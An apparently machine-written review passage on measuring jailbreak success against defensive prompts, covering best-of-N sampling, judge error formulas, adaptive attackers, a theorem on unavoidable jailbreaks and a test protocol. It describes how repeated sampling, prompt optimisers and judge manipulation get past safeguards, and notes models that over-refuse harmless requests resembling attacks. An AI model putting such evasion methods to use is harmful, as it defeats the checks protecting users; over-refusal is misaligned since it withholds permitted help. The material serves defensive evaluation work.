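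*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) fits a beta distribution to such counts from 100 attempts per request and uses it to predict the ASR after 1,000. The predictions were off by less than two percentage points on average (the paper gives both 1.66 and 1.25), compared with 12 for a simpler method. The paper also found that the ranking of two attacks can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the attack with the lower success rate on a single attempt had overtaken the other by 15 attempts. The ranking of two defensive prompts could presumably change too, so a developer should compare them at the number of attempts that a real attacker might make.

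These predictions assume that every attempt on a request has the same chance of success. An attacker who learns from the model's refusals may improve with each attempt, and the predictions would then be too low.

Differences in the number of attempts have also led to misleading comparisons between attacks. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper et al., 2026) describes a study that reported an ASR of 89% for its new attack and 31% for GCG, but gave the new attack 392 attempts at each request and GCG only one.

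Chouldechova and colleagues also show how much an attacker can gain just by repeating a request. An earlier comparison of jailbreaks had reported that Llama-2-7B complied with 31% of 160 plain requests when asked once. When Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each request, with the model set to be more random, 83% of the requests got at least one compliant response. The best jailbreak in the earlier comparison had reached 88%, though with a different judge. A test of repeated jailbreaks therefore needs a comparison with repeated plain requests. The 83% doesn't measure danger, though, because some of the requests were hardly harmful, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps.

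### Errors by the judge

All these rates count the responses that a judge classified as harmful. Let $h$ be the true share of harmful responses, $d$ the share of harmful responses that the judge detects and $f$ the share of harmless responses that it wrongly flags. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected measured rate as

$$m = d\,h + f\,(1-h).$$

A judge's errors can make a fairly safe prompt look bad or a dangerous one look better than it is. If 1% of responses are harmful, and the judge detects 90% of them and wrongly flags 3% of the others, the measured rate is $0.9\% + 2.97\% \approx 3.9\%$, and more than three-quarters of the flagged responses are harmless. If 10% are harmful, and the judge detects 70% of them and flags no harmless ones, the measured rate is 7%.

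A developer who knows $d$ and $f$ can solve for the true rate:

$$h = \frac{m-f}{d-f}.$$

When harm is rare, a small error in $f$ can greatly change the estimate of the true rate. With a measured rate of 3.87% and $d = 0.9$, the true rate is 1% if the judge wrongly flags 3% of harmless responses, but 2.1% if it wrongly flags 2%.

Judge errors can reverse the order of two prompts. Suppose prompt A has a true harm rate of 1% and makes the model give long, safe alternatives that mention the danger. The judge wrongly flags 3% of these, so A's measured rate is 3.9%. Prompt B has a true rate of 2% but makes the model refuse briefly, and the judge wrongly flags only 1% of its harmless responses. B's measured rate is 2.8%, so it looks safer than A although its true harm rate is twice as high. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the judge's errors separately for each system and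 each attack. A developer comparing prompts should do the same for each prompt.

The judges used in this research vary widely in quality. Chao and colleagues compared six of them with the majority vote of three experts on 300 responses, including these five:

| Judge | Harmful responses missed | Harmless responses flagged |
|---|---|---|
| List of phrases | 9.1% | 64.2% |
| Original Llama Guard | 60.9% | 9.0% |
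| HarmBench classifier | 12.7% | 26.8% |
| GPT-4 | 9.1% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3-70B with a custom prompt | 5.5% | 11.6% |

These figures cast some doubt on the results for RPO and PAT. Mo and colleagues used a similar list of phrases for three of PAT's five attacks, and Zhou and colleagues used Llama Guard for RPO on JailbreakBench. But putting these error rates into the formula would not correct the published results. A judge that missed 60.9% of harmful responses could not measure a rate above 39.1%, yet Zhou and colleagues measured 82% with Llama Guard for one attack on undefended Vicuna. Either they used a later version of Llama Guard or its error rates were different on their responses.

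On 859 responses labelled by people, the MLCommons benchmark's judge missed 16.4% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the harmless ones. With those error rates, the judge would flag at least 37.9% of responses even if all of them were harmless, but the benchmark's overall rate under attack was 18.65%. The judge must therefore have wrongly flagged a much smaller share of the benchmark's own responses. Maple and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise estimates.

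*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four judges with 6,642 human labels and finds that their accuracy under attack was often close to chance. People labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged, which leaves out many obvious refusals, so the result doesn't show that judges get half of all responses wrong. The paper also leaves unclear how many of those flags were false alarms, because its counts imply that 22% of the labelled responses were harmful, while its percentages give 78%.

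The paper points out that repeated attempts give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, and its errors are independent, an attacker who gets 100 harmless responses to a request has a 63% chance of at least one apparent success. One remedy the paper recommends is to collect several flagged responses to each request. Another is to multiply the attack success rate by the share of flagged responses that are actually harmful, but this can only lower the rate, because it ignores harmful responses that the judge missed.

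An attacker may also manipulate the judge directly. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) finds that judges remain vulnerable to this, and that how well they resist depends heavily on the model used and its instructions.

A statistical guarantee covers only measured harm, so these errors affect it even if its bounds allow for a change in the mix of queries. To put an upper limit on true harm, people have to check some of the responses that the judge passed as harmless. If they check 300 at random and find no harm, the developer can be 95% confident that at most 1% of the passed responses are harmful. Adding this 1% to the certified limit on the share of flagged responses gives a limit on true harm. The chance of error is slightly higher for this combined limit because both limits have to hold.

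### Attackers who adapt

Chao and colleagues point out that an attack prepared on an undefended model gives only a lower limit on the worst-case ASR. An attacker who knows the defence can use the same attack or look for a better one. The RPO and PAT papers include tests against adaptive attacks, but a defence's designers may not be the best people to break it.

Independent tests have been much less favourable. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, retested 12 defences, including RPO, and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although earlier tests of most of the defences had found attack success rates near zero. The new rates aren't comparable between defences, and they overstate what a casual user could do because the attackers had ample computing power. Prompt optimisers can also be part of the threat. Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues (2026), in *When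 Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking*, found that optimisers designed for harmless tasks can greatly weaken a model's safeguards, and that fixed test sets may therefore understate the risk.

### Whether jailbreaks are unavoidable

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, give a theoretical argument that safety training can't prevent jailbreaks. They divide a prompt into a concept, such as building a bomb, and a query, which is the wording around it. The attacker may change only the query. A prompt counts as a jailbreak if the model has a probability of at least $p$ of giving a harmful answer. They expect $p$ to be very small, in which case the attacker might need about $1/p$ tries to get one harmful answer.

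Their theorem concerns a model produced by some training process. The probability that an attacker can find a jailbreak for a given harmful concept is at least

$$1 - \gamma_s\,\big(1-\Phi(a_\epsilon)\big).$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A model can divide its probability between the possible answers in many ways, and $1-\Phi(a_\epsilon)$ is an upper limit on the share of these that are safe and out of the attacker's reach. This limit shrinks as the attacker gets stronger and as the ratio of harmful to safe answers grows. The number $\gamma_s$ measures how strongly training favours this safe region. It is the highest concentration of trained models anywhere in the region, relative to an even spread over all the possibilities.

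Suppose the safe region is at most 0.1% of the possibilities. If training makes models at most ten times as concentrated there as an even spread would, a jailbreak exists with probability at least $1 - 10 \times 0.001 = 99\%$. If that limit is 1,000 times instead of ten, the lower bound is zero and the theorem gives no information.

If training always produced models in the safe region, $\gamma_s$ would be large enough to make the bound zero or negative. The theorem therefore allows for a perfectly safe model, despite its title, "Jailbreak is unavoidable". It shows that jailbreaks are likely unless training concentrates models in a very small safe region, which is what safety training tries to do.

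The theorem also assumes that harmful answers remain among the model's possible outputs after training. This is plausible for a model protected only by a defensive prompt, since the prompt doesn't change the weights, but a separate filter that blocked harmful text could break the assumption. The theorem further assumes that the attacker can shift the model's probabilities towards harmful answers by a distance $\epsilon$, so it can't show how long an attack would take or how much a particular defensive prompt would reduce $\epsilon$. Su and colleagues add that their framework may not cover conversations with several messages.

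Developers can make jailbreaks less frequent even if they can't eliminate them. Su and colleagues lowered the average attack success rate on HarmBench from 42.0% to 37.0% by changing safety training. The retests by Nasr and colleagues are a stronger reason than the theorem to expect a determined attacker to get past a defensive prompt.

### A test protocol

A developer could combine these tests as follows:

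1. Before the search, the developer writes down what counts as harm, the highest acceptable rate, and the attacker's access and budget. The budget includes the attempts per request, the messages per conversation and the computing time.
2. The developer divides the harmful and harmless requests into separate sets for the search, the selection and the final test. All versions of a request go into the same set. If the prompt needs a certificate, the selection set can serve as the calibration set.
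3. At least one whole family of attacks stays out of both the search and the selection.
4. In the final test, people who didn't design the prompt attack it with the agreed budget. They also attack a simple hand-written prompt and the model without a prompt, and adapt their attacks afresh each time.
5. A judge that had no part in the search scores the responses. People then check random samples of the flagged and passed responses for each prompt, without knowing which prompt produced them.
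6. The developer reports the share of requests with at least one harmful response after one attempt, after ten and after the full budget, with an interval for each. The report lists each attack family separately, because an average can hide one that nearly always works.
7. The same table gives the over-refusal rate for ordinary requests from the product's users, for harmless requests that sound dangerous, and for harmless requests inside the jailbreaks used in the test.

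The tests include harmless requests inside jailbreaks because a model can learn to reject anything that looks like an attack. Maple and colleagues mention this as one way a model could seem safer under attack than without it. A developer might accept such refusals, since few ordinary users write in this style, but should know that they account for part of the improvement.

Under the full protocol, the final test would need 450,000 responses for 300 harmful requests, 100 attempts on each, five attack families and three prompts. The developer could avoid most of these by making ten attempts on every request and 100 only on a random sample of requests.

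The developer should run the final test only once for each prompt. If a prompt fails and the developer revises it, the revised prompt needs new test requests, just as it would need a new calibration set.
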